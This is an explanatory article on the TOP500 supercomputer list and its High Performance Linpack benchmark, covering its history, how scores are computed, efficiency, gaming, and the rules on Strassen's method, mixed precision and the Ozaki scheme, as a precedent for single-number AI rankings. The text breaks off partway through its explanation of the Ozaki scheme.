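# The TOP500 list and its Linpack benchmark as a precedent for ranking AI systems by a single score

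## What the TOP500 is and what a compute score measures

The TOP500 is a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose test results have reached its editors. It has come out every June and November since 1993 and ranks the machines by a single number, the speed at which each one solves a very large system of linear equations. The test is called Linpack, and the current version is High Performance Linpack (HPL). A machine's score is the number of arithmetic operations the problem requires divided by the time the machine takes.

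People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence also rely on single numbers. The TOP500's 33-year history is evidence of what happens to such a number once money and prestige depend on it.

### Origins in Mannheim

From 1986 Hans Meuer, a professor at the University of Mannheim, opened his annual supercomputing seminar with a count of the supercomputers each manufacturer had installed worldwide. At first the count made sense because "supercomputer" meant only a vector machine, which applies the same instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, from a company such as Cray, Fujitsu or NEC. By the end of the decade, manufacturers were also selling smaller vector machines and massively parallel ones, which link hundreds or thousands of simpler processors. A small Convex counted for as much as the biggest Cray, and Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recall in *The TOP500 List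 and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that counting installations of such different sizes no longer produced meaningful data about the market.

Meuer and Erich Strohmaier, who had joined his staff in 1990, tried other metrics for two years. They settled on a fixed-length list of systems ranked by actual performance. The length was partly accidental, since the old statistics had ended with 530 systems and Meuer was fond of the Forbes 500, as he told Tabor (2012) in *The TOP500 Celebrates 20th Anniversary, Will it Survive 20 More?* Jack Dongarra, who had introduced the Linpack benchmark, joined in 1993, and Horst Simon followed in 2000.

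A CM-5 from Thinking Machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory took first place on the first list, in June 1993. It had 1,024 processors and ran Linpack at 59.7 billion operations per second. Five months later, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel took first place with about twice that speed and only 140 processors, so a ranking by processor count would have ranked the slower machine higher.

### Why the founders chose Linpack

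The founders required measured speeds to keep out what Strohmaier and colleagues call "unsubstantiated and often outlandish" estimates, some for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. A measured run also shows that the machine can keep running for the length of the test. According to TOP500's *About*, many new systems were too unstable to run Linpack at all.

The editors justified choosing Linpack mainly by the availability of results. In the early 1990s it had far more documented results than any other test. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a NASA suite, were closer to real scientific programs, but Strohmaier and colleagues found that none of them had enough results to rank more than 40 percent of the systems. Linpack also lets the user enlarge the problem to suit the machine, so the same test has served for computers that differ in speed by twelve orders of magnitude. The editors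 argue that any other benchmark would have been just as specific, and that results for every system would have been harder to get.

That was a good argument in 1993, when the editors needed 500 comparable results at once. It is a weaker argument for keeping Linpack, since the results are now plentiful partly because the editors ask for them. Still, rival lists have had trouble attracting entries. The Graph500, which ranks machines on searching large networks of data, started in 2010 and had fewer than 200 systems by July 2015. The editors also openly state another motive, which is that a single benchmark is the easiest way to get manufacturers, countries and computing sites to compete.

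The TOP500 project has never presented the score as a general measure of a computer. Its page *The Linpack Benchmark* says the score does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". The project advises computing centres to choose a machine using tests drawn from their own programs, and it complains that politicians treat a rank as valid for every application. Meuer told Tabor that Linpack was not the best tool for ranking supercomputers, just the one available.

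### Who runs the list now

Dongarra, Simon and Strohmaier controlled the list for most of its life, and ISC Group, the Meuer family's conference company, managed the project after Hans Meuer died in 2014. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports an announcement at the November 2025 supercomputing conference in St. Louis that the TOP500 would pass to SIGHPC, the high-performance computing group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

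The handover to ACM took place at the Hamburg conference in June 2026. ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026) names a steering committee of seven: the three long-standing editors, SIGHPC's chair Christine Harvey, Satoshi Matsuoka, Wu Feng and Anders Jensen. It also says a new technical committee will produce the list, starting with the November 2026 edition. Martin Meuer, Hans's son, said the family had looked for an organisation that would not try to make money from the project.

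The people who oversee the TOP500 come from the field they rank. For example, according to *TOP500 Supercomputers* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025), Dongarra is affiliated with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which owns the machine in third place. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field.

### Operations and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers in a version of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. Calculating 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 takes two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A gigaflop/s is 10⁹ operations per second, a teraflop/s is 10¹², a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸.

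Operations are not all alike, because number formats differ in how many bits (binary digits) each number takes up. This is the precision of the arithmetic. The fraction one third shows what goes missing as the bits run out:

| Format | Bits | One third, as stored |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 0.3333333333333333 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.333984375 |
| FP8 (common version with 3 fraction bits) | 8 | 0.34375 |
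| FP4 | 4 | 0.5 |

A weather or physics simulation may run for millions of steps, each building on the last, and small errors can accumulate, so scientists often need FP64. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, and AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. (With FP4, the hardware usually applies a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.) Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second.

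A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the precision is known. HPL requires FP64, while HPL-MxP, a companion test, permits lower precision for most of the work. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL and 7.92 on HPL-MxP, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). El Capitan, the American machine in second place, is slower than LineShine on HPL, at 1.809, but faster on HPL-MxP, at 16.7, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report.

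### Speed and total work

FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is an amount, like litres per minute and litres. People write both as "flops", which causes endless confusion.

In the run that placed it among the exascale machines (those above one exaflop/s), the German machine JUPITER sustained 1,000,184 teraflop/s for two hours and seven minutes, Lockwood reports. That rate over 7,620 seconds gives a total of about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A computer a tenth as fast could do the same work in about 21 hours.

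A higher rate also doesn't always mean that a program finishes sooner, because it may be performing operations that a better method would skip. Lockwood quotes an example from the winning entry for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing applications. The team ran several versions of a tsunami-modelling code on El Capitan's hardware. The version that finished soonest reached 5.2 percent of the theoretical peak speed, while a slower one reached 5.5 percent.

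### Theoretical and measured speed

The TOP500 publishes two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated from the machine's specification. Rmax is the highest speed the machine reached on HPL, and the list ranks machines by Rmax.

LineShine's Rpeak can be calculated from its processor's specifications and its core count. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives a maximum of 60.3 teraflop/s in FP64 for the processor, which has 304 cores (units that each carry out their own instructions) running at 1.55 billion clock cycles per second. This equals 128 operations per core per cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, or 45,360 chips, and 45,360 × 60.3 teraflop/s is about 2.74 exaflop/s. No real program reaches this rate, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

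TOP500 (2026) announced the latest edition on 16 November 2026 in Chicago, with the ten leading machines unchanged since June and a record low of 27 new entries. These are the top five, with speeds in exaflop/s:

| Rank | System | Site | Rmax | Rpeak | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
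| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak speed (Rpeak), but LineShine ranks first because it reaches a larger share of its peak on Linpack. A list ordered by Rpeak would have kept the United States in first place. LineShine's Linpack score (Rmax) is about 37 million times that of the CM-5, which led the list in 1993 and reached 46 percent of its own peak.

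### Three single numbers for AI

Like a Linpack score, an AI computer's speed in FLOP/s describes hardware. But AI companies usually announce a theoretical peak in BF16, FP8 or FP4, whereas the TOP500 ranks computers by measured speed in FP64, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, it is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A computer that sustained one exaflop/s in the relevant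 precision would need about 73 days, and one ten times as fast would need about a week. The total is the same on both computers, so training compute describes how a model was made without identifying the machine that did the work.

A capability index summarizes what a model can do by combining its results on several tests or comparisons into one number, which has no physical unit. Suppose model A scores 90 on mathematics and 50 on programming, while model B scores 60 and 75. A plain average puts A ahead, 70 to 67.5, but counting programming twice puts B ahead, 70 to 63. The order depends on a judgment about what matters. The TOP500's editors made such a judgment once, when they picked Linpack, whereas the publisher of an index makes one again whenever the tests or their weights change.

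The three numbers are loosely connected. A faster computer can supply more training compute in a given time, and more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. But better data and better training methods also raise capability without extra operations, so a ranking by one number is poor evidence of the ranking by another. The TOP500 is a direct precedent only for ranking computers by speed. Extending it to training compute and capability is an analogy that needs to be justified.

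### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a score or rank without a matching gain in what the score is meant to indicate, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is probably too strong, because a measure under pressure can lose only part of its value, and we need evidence to determine how much.

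The ranking can distort what people buy even if nobody cheats. Strohmaier and colleagues concede that Linpack is very insensitive to memory performance. So a buyer with a fixed budget who wants a high rank will do better to buy more arithmetic units than faster memory, even if the programs scientists will run on the machine spend most of their time waiting for memory.

The TOP500's rules let entrants tune their runs by choosing the size of the problem, optimising the software for their own machine and submitting their best result. JUPITER's exascale run seems to have used all 5,884 of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the system). Lockwood thinks ordinary users are unlikely to have every node available, because in a machine that large something is nearly always broken. Whether tuning counts as gaming depends on who else benefits. A faster mathematics library also helps other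 programs, but running the benchmark when no nodes happen to have failed helps only the score.

Selective reporting gives true numbers but leaves out others that would change the impression. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) is a mild example. It reports LineShine's first places on HPL and on HPCG, a companion test that depends mainly on memory speed, but does not mention HPL-MxP, on which LineShine came fourth in June. The omission is quite possibly just for brevity. An admirer of El Capitan could as easily quote only HPL-MxP and Rpeak. Owners can also decline to submit a machine, which makes the list itself selective even if every figure in it is correct.

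False reporting means claiming a speed that the machine never reached, like the estimates for non-existent computers that the founders wanted to keep off the list. To guard against it, the editors reserve the right to verify results independently and exclude invalid ones. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* also disqualifies any system whose major purpose is a high TOP500 ranking. This rule can exclude a machine even if all its reported results are accurate, and to apply it the editors would have to judge why the owner built the machine.

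## How a Linpack score is computed

LINPACK was originally a library of Fortran routines for solving systems of linear equations. Jack Dongarra and three colleagues published its users' guide in 1979, with an appendix listing the times that 23 widely used computers took to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Readers could use these times to estimate how long a larger problem would take. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, so 1,000 equations take about 1,000 times as long as 100.

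*The LINPACK Benchmark: Past, Present, and Future* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". Adding computers to its table of results began as little more than a hobby, and by 2002 the table covered over 1,300 systems. LAPACK, a newer library that wastes less time moving data, has since replaced LINPACK, so the benchmark is named after obsolete software. The 1979 table was a good guide for its first readers because they meant to run the program it timed, but people who later used it to compare computers in general did not have that reason to rely on it.

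### Three versions of the test

A matrix is a table of numbers, here the coefficients of the equations, and n is both the number of equations and the width of the matrix. In the oldest version of the test, n is 100, which suited the computers of 1979 because they had little memory. Entrants may not change anything in the supplied Fortran program, even a comment, so only the compiler (the software that translates Fortran into machine instructions) can speed it up. A second version sets n at 1,000 and lets entrants write their own solver. The version used for the TOP500 also lets them choose n.

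TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fastest computers over the years on all three. Speeds here are in gigaflop/s:

| Version | Fastest in 1991 | Fastest in 2006 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100, fixed program | 0.403 (Cray C90) | 2.177 (NEC SX-8, 1 processor) | 5-fold |
| n = 1,000, any solver | 4.0 (Fujitsu VP2600) | 75.1 (NEC SX-8, 8 processors) | 19-fold |
| Any n, any solver | 4.0 (Fujitsu VP2600) | 280,600 (IBM Blue Gene/L) | 70,000-fold |

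A matrix with n = 1,000 has a million entries, fewer than eight for each of Blue Gene/L's 131,072 processors, so a machine of that kind could never run at full speed on the smaller tests. The mismatch is far greater now. At its measured speed, LineShine would finish the n = 1,000 problem in 0.3 nanoseconds, less than half a clock cycle of its processors. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the time for a single hop across its network as about 1.07 microseconds, which is more than 3,000 times as long.

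Letting n grow with the machine avoids this, but entrants then solve problems of different sizes. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel solved 31,920 equations in 1993, and LineShine solved 37,647,359.

### Three equations by hand

HPL uses Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for removing one unknown at a time. This example has three equations:

| Step | Equation 1 | Equation 2 | Equation 3 |
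|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2x + 5y + 5z = 27 | 4x + 2y + 6z = 26 | 2x + 3y + 7z = 29 |
| Swap equations 1 and 2 | 4x + 2y + 6z = 26 | 2x + 5y + 5z = 27 | 2x + 3y + 7z = 29 |
| Subtract half of equation 1 from the others | 4x + 2y + 6z = 26 | 4y + 2z = 14 | 2y + 4z = 16 |
| Subtract half of equation 2 from equation 3 | 4x + 2y + 6z = 26 | 4y + 2z = 14 | 3z = 9 |

The last equation gives z = 3. Putting that into equation 2 gives y = 2, and equation 1 then gives x = 1. This final stage, working upwards from the bottom, is called back-substitution.

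The swap at the start is called partial pivoting. Before removing an unknown, the method finds the equation where that unknown has the largest coefficient in size and moves that equation to the top. The multipliers (here all ½) then never exceed 1 in size, which helps keep rounding errors from growing. Pivoting also avoids dividing by zero when the top coefficient is 0.

The multipliers and the final coefficients together make up the LU factorization. It writes the matrix, with its rows in their new order, as a lower triangle L times an upper triangle U:

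```
4  2  6       1  0  0       4  2  6
2  5  5   =   ½  1  0   ×   0  4  2
2  3  7       ½  ½  1       0  0  3
```

Most of the work lies in updating the part of the matrix that remains after each elimination. When x disappears from equations 2 and 3, the coefficients of y and z change by the product of a column of multipliers and the rest of the top row:

```
5  5       ½                  4  2
3  7   −   ½   ×  (2  6)  =   2  4
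```

When m rows and m columns remain, the update changes m² numbers, each with one multiplication and one subtraction, for a total of 2m² operations. Adding these up as m falls from n − 1 to 1 gives about ⅔n³ operations. The right-hand sides and the back-substitution add a much smaller number, proportional to n².

### What happens during an HPL run

*HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) is a free program for running the benchmark. It needs two outside libraries, one for passing messages between processors and one for matrix arithmetic. Manufacturers tune the arithmetic library for their own chips, and the rules also let entrants rewrite the solver.

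Many copies of the program, called processes, work together, and each fills its share of the matrix with pseudo-random numbers. The resulting matrix is dense, meaning that it has few or no zeros to skip. Timing starts once the matrix is filled and all the processes are ready, and it stops when they have the solution. The official time is that of the slowest process.

HPL cuts the matrix into square blocks and deals them out to a grid of processes, a bit like cards. With four processes, numbered 1 to 4, in a 2 by 2 grid, the owners of a matrix of 16 blocks are:

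```
1  2  1  2
3  4  3  4
1  2  1  2
3  4  3  4
```

Elimination finishes the top rows and left columns first. If process 1 owned the whole top-left quarter, it would have nothing to do in the second half of the run. With this arrangement, all four processes still have a block to work on when only the bottom-right quarter remains.

Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, give the settings for a run at 1.012 exaflop/s on the American machine in fourth place. The matrix had n = 28,773,888, the blocks were 384 wide, and the grid had 162 rows and 342 columns of processes, spread over 9,234 nodes. HPL eliminates a whole block of unknowns at a time, so the run took 74,932 rounds. Each round has four stages:

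1. The processes holding the leftmost 384 unfinished columns, called the panel, factor it. They have to find and share the largest entry for every one of the 384 columns, which takes many small messages.
2. These processes broadcast the finished panel along the rows of the grid.
3. All the processes exchange rows in the rest of the matrix, to match the swaps made in the panel.
4. Each process updates its part of the remaining matrix by multiplying two matrices and subtracting the product. This stage needs no messages.

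The next round repeats these steps on a matrix with 384 fewer rows and columns. After the last round, the processes perform back-substitution.

A fast run keeps the arithmetic units busy during the first three stages. HPL does this with look-ahead, which updates the next panel's columns first and starts factoring them while the rest of the update continues. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works on Frontier. Frontier's GPUs (graphics processors, which now supply most of the arithmetic in many supercomputers) account for over 98 percent of each node's peak speed. The GPUs multiply matrices while the CPU, the ordinary processor, factors the next panel.

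In a test on one such node, with n = 256,000, all the other stages finished while the multiplications were running for the first half of the rounds, and the node ran at about 175 teraflop/s. Later the remaining matrix was too small to keep the GPUs busy, and the average for the whole run fell to 153 teraflop/s. The second half of the rounds took about a quarter of the time, though it involved only an eighth of the arithmetic because the remaining matrix was by then half as wide. Goto and colleagues saw the same pattern on Aurora, where row swaps took longer than multiplication near the end.

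### The score and the accuracy check

The full formula for the score, with the time in seconds, is:

**score = (⅔n³ + 2n²) / time**

TOP500's FAQ includes the output of an n = 100 run that took 1.498 milliseconds. The formula gives 686,667 operations, and dividing by the time gives 458 million operations per second.

The operation count is a convention and can differ from the number of operations performed. For three equations the formula gives 36 operations, although the method above needs only 28 (including the divisions). At the sizes on the TOP500 the difference is negligible, because the 2n² term is less than a millionth of the total. The convention matters more when an entrant uses a method that needs far fewer operations, because the entrant would still get credit for the full ⅔n³. The rules therefore forbid some shortcuts.

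A fast wrong answer earns nothing. After the clock stops, HPL generates the same random matrix again, because the elimination has overwritten the first copy, and puts the solution back into the equations. In the usual notation A is the matrix, x the solution and b the right-hand side, so Ax − b is the amount by which the solution misses. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet give this form of the test:

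**r = ‖Ax − b‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ · n · ε)**

The double bars denote the size of a matrix or a list of numbers, and ε is the relative rounding error of a single operation, about 10⁻¹⁶ in FP64. The denominator is roughly the error that rounding alone could explain. According to Netlib's *HPL Tuning*, r is typically about 0.001 and the usual limit is 16. A run that slightly exceeds the limit, at 35.6 for example, may still be correct. A real failure produces a value of perhaps a million or more, so the exact limit hardly matters.

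This check takes unusually little computation, about 2n² operations compared with ⅔n³ to find the solution. But it tests only the answer, so a low value of r can't prove that every step of the calculation used 64-bit numbers.

### Why large problems run close to peak

The matrix has n² entries, and solving the system takes about ⅔n³ operations, or about ⅔n operations per entry. That is about 67 when n = 100 and about 15 million when n = 22 million.

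A processor can get close to its peak speed on matrix arithmetic only if it reuses numbers while they are in its small, fast memory. Multiplying two blocks that are each 512 wide takes 2 × 512³ operations on 2 × 512² numbers, or 512 operations for every number read. The original LINPACK program worked on one column at a time and did only about one operation for every number it moved. As a result, a Pentium 4 in the tables of Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet reached 24 percent of its peak speed on the n = 100 test and 46 percent at n = 1,000, compared with 69 percent for matrix multiplication alone. Many scientific programs can reuse few numbers this way, so memory speed limits them however large the problem is.

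In the model in Netlib's *HPL Scalability Analysis*, doubling n also roughly halves the share of time spent sending data between processors, because the volume of data sent grows as n² and the arithmetic as n³. The model predicts that efficiency will fall only slowly as a machine grows, if the memory per processor stays the same. This fits the measurements fairly well. Aurora's 9,234 nodes together reached 78.8 percent of 9,234 times the speed of a single node.

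A cluster at Oak Ridge shows the effect of n on one machine. With 64 processors, Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet report:

| n | Speed (gigaflop/s) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 26.4 |
| 10,000 | 45.0 |
| 25,000 | 61.0 |
| 53,000 | 67.5 |

The TOP500 records two sizes for this reason. Nmax is the size of the problem that gave the score, 53,000 for this cluster. N½ is the size at which the machine reaches half that score, here 5,700. A low N½ relative to Nmax means the machine is already fast on much smaller problems.

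TOP500 lists a strange N½ for LineShine of 29,880,729, or 79 percent of Nmax, which would mean that cutting n by a fifth halves the speed. To the nearest whole number, the figure equals Nmax divided by the cube root of 2, which is the size that requires half the work, not the size that runs at half the speed. Someone probably calculated it from Nmax instead of measuring it. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on Rmax, but it suggests that the secondary figures on the list get less scrutiny than the score.

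### Choosing the settings

Entrants want n to be as large as possible. TOP500's FAQ recommends a matrix that fills about 80 percent of memory, leaving the rest for the operating system and other needs. If the matrix is too big, the computer starts moving data to and from disk and slows down badly. LineShine's matrix took up 11.3 of its about 13 petabytes of memory, or 87 percent.

Large blocks allow more reuse of data, but small ones spread the work more evenly and make it easier to overlap communication with arithmetic. The FAQ suggests a block width between 32 and 256, but that advice is old. Aurora used 384, and Chalmers and colleagues typically choose 512 for Frontier's nodes, whose GPUs need larger blocks to reach full speed. The grid of processes should usually be square or somewhat wider than it is tall, like Aurora's 162 by 342 grid.

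HPL reads its settings from a 31-line input file and can try every combination of the values listed there. One example in Netlib's guide produces 108 combinations for the panel factorization alone. Trying them all is practical on a small cluster, but a full exascale machine is too expensive to tie up for hundreds of trial runs. Goto and colleagues had limited time on the whole of Aurora and generally could not test one setting at a time, so they can't tell how much each choice contributed. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Aurora's score rose from 0.585 to 1.012 exaflop/s. Almost all of the gain came from using 9,234 nodes instead of 5,439, since the speed per node rose by only about 2 percent.

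### How long a run takes

Consider a machine that has 5 petabytes of memory and sustains 1 exaflop/s on HPL:

- Filling 80 percent of the memory leaves 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes for the matrix.
- An FP64 number takes up 8 bytes, so the matrix can have 5 × 10¹⁴ entries.
- The square root of that gives n, about 22.4 million.
- The work is ⅔n³, or about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations.
- At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the run takes about 7,450 seconds, or two hours and four minutes.

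JUPITER's exascale run was almost the same length, at two hours and seven minutes. The formula gives about four and a half hours for LineShine, which has more memory relative to its speed. Dongarra puts LineShine's power consumption during the run at 40 to 42 megawatts, so the run used roughly 180 to 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

By the same formula, the Numerical Wind Tunnel's run in 1993 took only about three minutes. Runs have become longer because the work grows faster than the matrix. If a new machine has four times the memory and four times the speed, n doubles and the work grows eightfold, so the run takes twice as long. But memory has grown much more slowly than speed. LineShine is about 18 million times as fast as the Numerical Wind Tunnel, but its matrix is only 1.4 million times as large. If the matrix had grown as much as the speed, LineShine's run would last more than eight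 days.

Goto and colleagues point out that long runs are risky because a single fault can end the job. An entrant can reduce the risk by choosing a smaller n and accepting a slightly lower score. Cutting n by 10 percent removes 27 percent of the work.

### Efficiency

Efficiency is Rmax divided by Rpeak, which for LineShine is 2.198 / 2.736, or 80 percent. The other 20 percent is lost to everything that keeps the arithmetic units from working at full speed, including waiting for messages, factoring panels and the slow final rounds.

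In Dongarra's comparison, Japan's Fugaku reaches 81 percent and China's older Sunway TaihuLight 74 percent, well above El Capitan and Frontier. The two American machines get most of their speed from GPUs, while LineShine, Fugaku and TaihuLight have none. A likely reason, given by Chalmers and colleagues, is that arithmetic has sped up faster than communication, so the stages that depend on messages take up a growing share of the run. But JUPITER also uses GPUs and reaches 82 percent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

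Efficiency also depends on how Rpeak is calculated. Aurora's Rpeak includes the arithmetic speed of its CPUs, although the run used them mainly to factor panels and coordinate the GPUs. Goto and colleagues attribute Aurora's low efficiency of 51 percent partly to including the CPUs. A slower machine can also be more efficient. Removing some of El Capitan's arithmetic units would probably raise its efficiency, because the same network would have fewer of them to supply, but it would lower its score.

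## Which arithmetic the rules allow

A Linpack score is calculated from a fixed operation count, so an entrant could report a higher speed by solving the equations with fewer operations or faster ones. To prevent this, TOP500 requires LU factorization with partial pivoting and about ⅔n³ operations in FP64. This rules out fast matrix multiplication, low-precision solutions with later corrections, and emulation of floating-point numbers by integers, all of which can give answers accurate enough to pass HPL's check. TOP500 (2026) says in its call for participation that it excludes these methods to get comparable numbers from all computers.

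### Strassen's method

Nearly all of HPL's work is matrix multiplication. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, two by two, the usual method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Here A and B are the blocks of the two matrices and C the blocks of their product:

```
M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)     C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7
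M2 = (A21 + A22) B11            C12 = M3 + M5
M3 = A11 (B12 − B22)            C21 = M2 + M4
M4 = A22 (B21 − B11)            C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6
M5 = (A11 + A12) B22
M6 = (A21 − A11)(B11 + B12)
M7 = (A12 − A22)(B21 + B22)
```

This takes 18 additions and subtractions of blocks instead of 4, but when the blocks are large, these need far less arithmetic than a multiplication, so the total work falls to about seven eighths. If an HPL run spent all its time multiplying, its reported speed would rise to 8/7 of its former value, a gain of about 14 percent.

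The same trick also works on each of the seven smaller products, and using it at two levels would raise the score by up to 31 percent. With the full gain, JUPITER's score would be about 1.31 exaflop/s, more than its theoretical maximum of 1.226. In slides on the benchmark's history, Dongarra says Strassen's method is banned because it "confuses the op count and rate".

Entrants could use Strassen's method in practice. In 1990, Bailey, Lee and Horst Simon, later an editor of the TOP500, combined it with LAPACK routines on two Cray models, as they describe in *Using Strassen's Algorithm to Accelerate the Solution of Linear Systems*. HPL multiplies a tall, narrow panel by a short, wide one. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* (Huang, Smith and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method is practical for that shape, although conventional wisdom had long held that it was worthwhile only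 for very large, roughly square matrices.

There is also a numerical objection. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to work out this product:

```
1  0       1     0.01         1     0.01
0  1   ×   0.01  0.0001   =   0.01  0.0001
```

The usual method calculates the bottom-right entry exactly. Strassen's method calculates it as M1 − M2 + M3 + M6. M1 should be 2.0002, but the computer rounds it to 2.00, and the sum 2.00 − 1 + 0.0099 − 1.01 then rounds to 0. Rounding loses the small entry because the terms that should cancel are much larger.

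Each further level of Strassen's method roughly triples the worst-case error. But FP64 has digits to spare, and HPL's accuracy limit is some 16,000 times the typical value, so a run with one or two levels would very probably pass. Accuracy is a reason to be cautious with the method, but the argument for banning it outright is that it would make results harder to compare.

### Low precision and refinement

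Iterative refinement starts from a cheap, rough solution and corrects it. Take the single equation 3x = 1, and suppose fast hardware can give the reciprocal of 3 only to two digits, as 0.33. More precise hardware checks how far the equation is from being satisfied, and the rough reciprocal turns that error into a correction:

| x | Remaining error, 1 − 3x | Correction, 0.33 × error |
|---|---|---|
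| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 |
| 0.333333 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 |

Each round adds two correct digits, even though it uses the same approximate reciprocal of 3, 0.33. For a system of n equations, a low-precision LU factorization replaces 0.33. The factorization still takes about ⅔n³ operations, but they can be done in fast 16-bit arithmetic. Calculating the error in FP64 and solving for the correction takes only about 4n² operations per round. With 20 million equations, that is less than a millionth of the operations in the factorization.

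Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, compared the two approaches on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. The FP64 solver reached 16.9 teraflop/s. The solver that factorizes in FP16 and then refines the result reached 74.6 teraflop/s and did 5.8 times as much credited work per watt. The speed-up was only 2.9-fold on the newer H200, which has much faster FP64 hardware.

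Refinement can fail when the matrix has a high condition number, which means that small errors in the data can strongly affect the solution. With FP16 factors, the theory guarantees that simple refinement converges only when the condition number is below about 10,000. The Next Platform reports that NVIDIA's solver switches to full 64-bit arithmetic if the corrections aren't converging.

The HPL rules forbid iterative refinement, even when it gives an accurate answer, because almost all the operations in the official count would be done in low precision. The score would then measure the machine's 16-bit units, and a scientist whose program needs FP64 throughout could not expect anything close to that speed.

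### HPL-MxP as a separate test

Supporters of refinement got their own benchmark instead. The Next Platform reports that NVIDIA worked with Oak Ridge and the universities of Tennessee and Manchester to adapt HPL to the new solver. The resulting benchmark, HPL-AI (now HPL-MxP), performs the LU factorization in low precision and then refines the answer with GMRES (Dongarra and Luszczek, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, 2025). GMRES is an iterative method that combines successive corrections to make the remaining error as small as possible, and it works on harder matrices than simple refinement does.

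These are the scores of four exascale machines in exaflop/s, with the HPL-MxP figures for the American machines from Открытые системы:

| System | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

El Capitan's HPL-MxP score of 16.7 exaflops is almost six times its theoretical FP64 maximum of 2.821 exaflops. This is possible because HPL-MxP uses the same operation count as HPL, so the score is the FP64 speed that a machine would have needed to solve the problem in the same time by the ordinary method. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, the American machines gain more than LineShine because they have fast mixed-precision hardware that it lacks.

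The ratio overstates the benefit of low precision because the two tests use different matrices. Lockwood points out in *HPL-MxP* that HPL-MxP generates well-conditioned matrices that need no pivoting, which also reduces communication between processors.

The benchmark was created to reward low precision, and for several years its rules allowed any precision for the factorization. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic units, and so roughly doubles the score for the same problem and final accuracy. Lockwood reports that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology submitted both a 16-bit and an 8-bit run on its ABCI 3.0 machine, which therefore held both sixth and tenth place in November 2025. The rules now set a minimum of 16 bits.

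### The Ozaki scheme step by step

The Ozaki scheme, which the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues introduced in 2012, also uses low-precision hardware. It assembles each FP64 matrix product from smaller products that the hardware can calculate exactly, rather than starting from a rough solution.

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum such as 3.14 × 1.25 + 0.27 × 6.08, which equals 5.5666. Suppose the hardware can multiply only whole numbers up to 100, though it can add up larger totals. The original version, now known as Ozaki-I, works like this:

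1. Multiply every number by 100 to get whole numbers. The sum becomes 314 × 125 + 27 × 608, and the answer will be 10,000 times too large.
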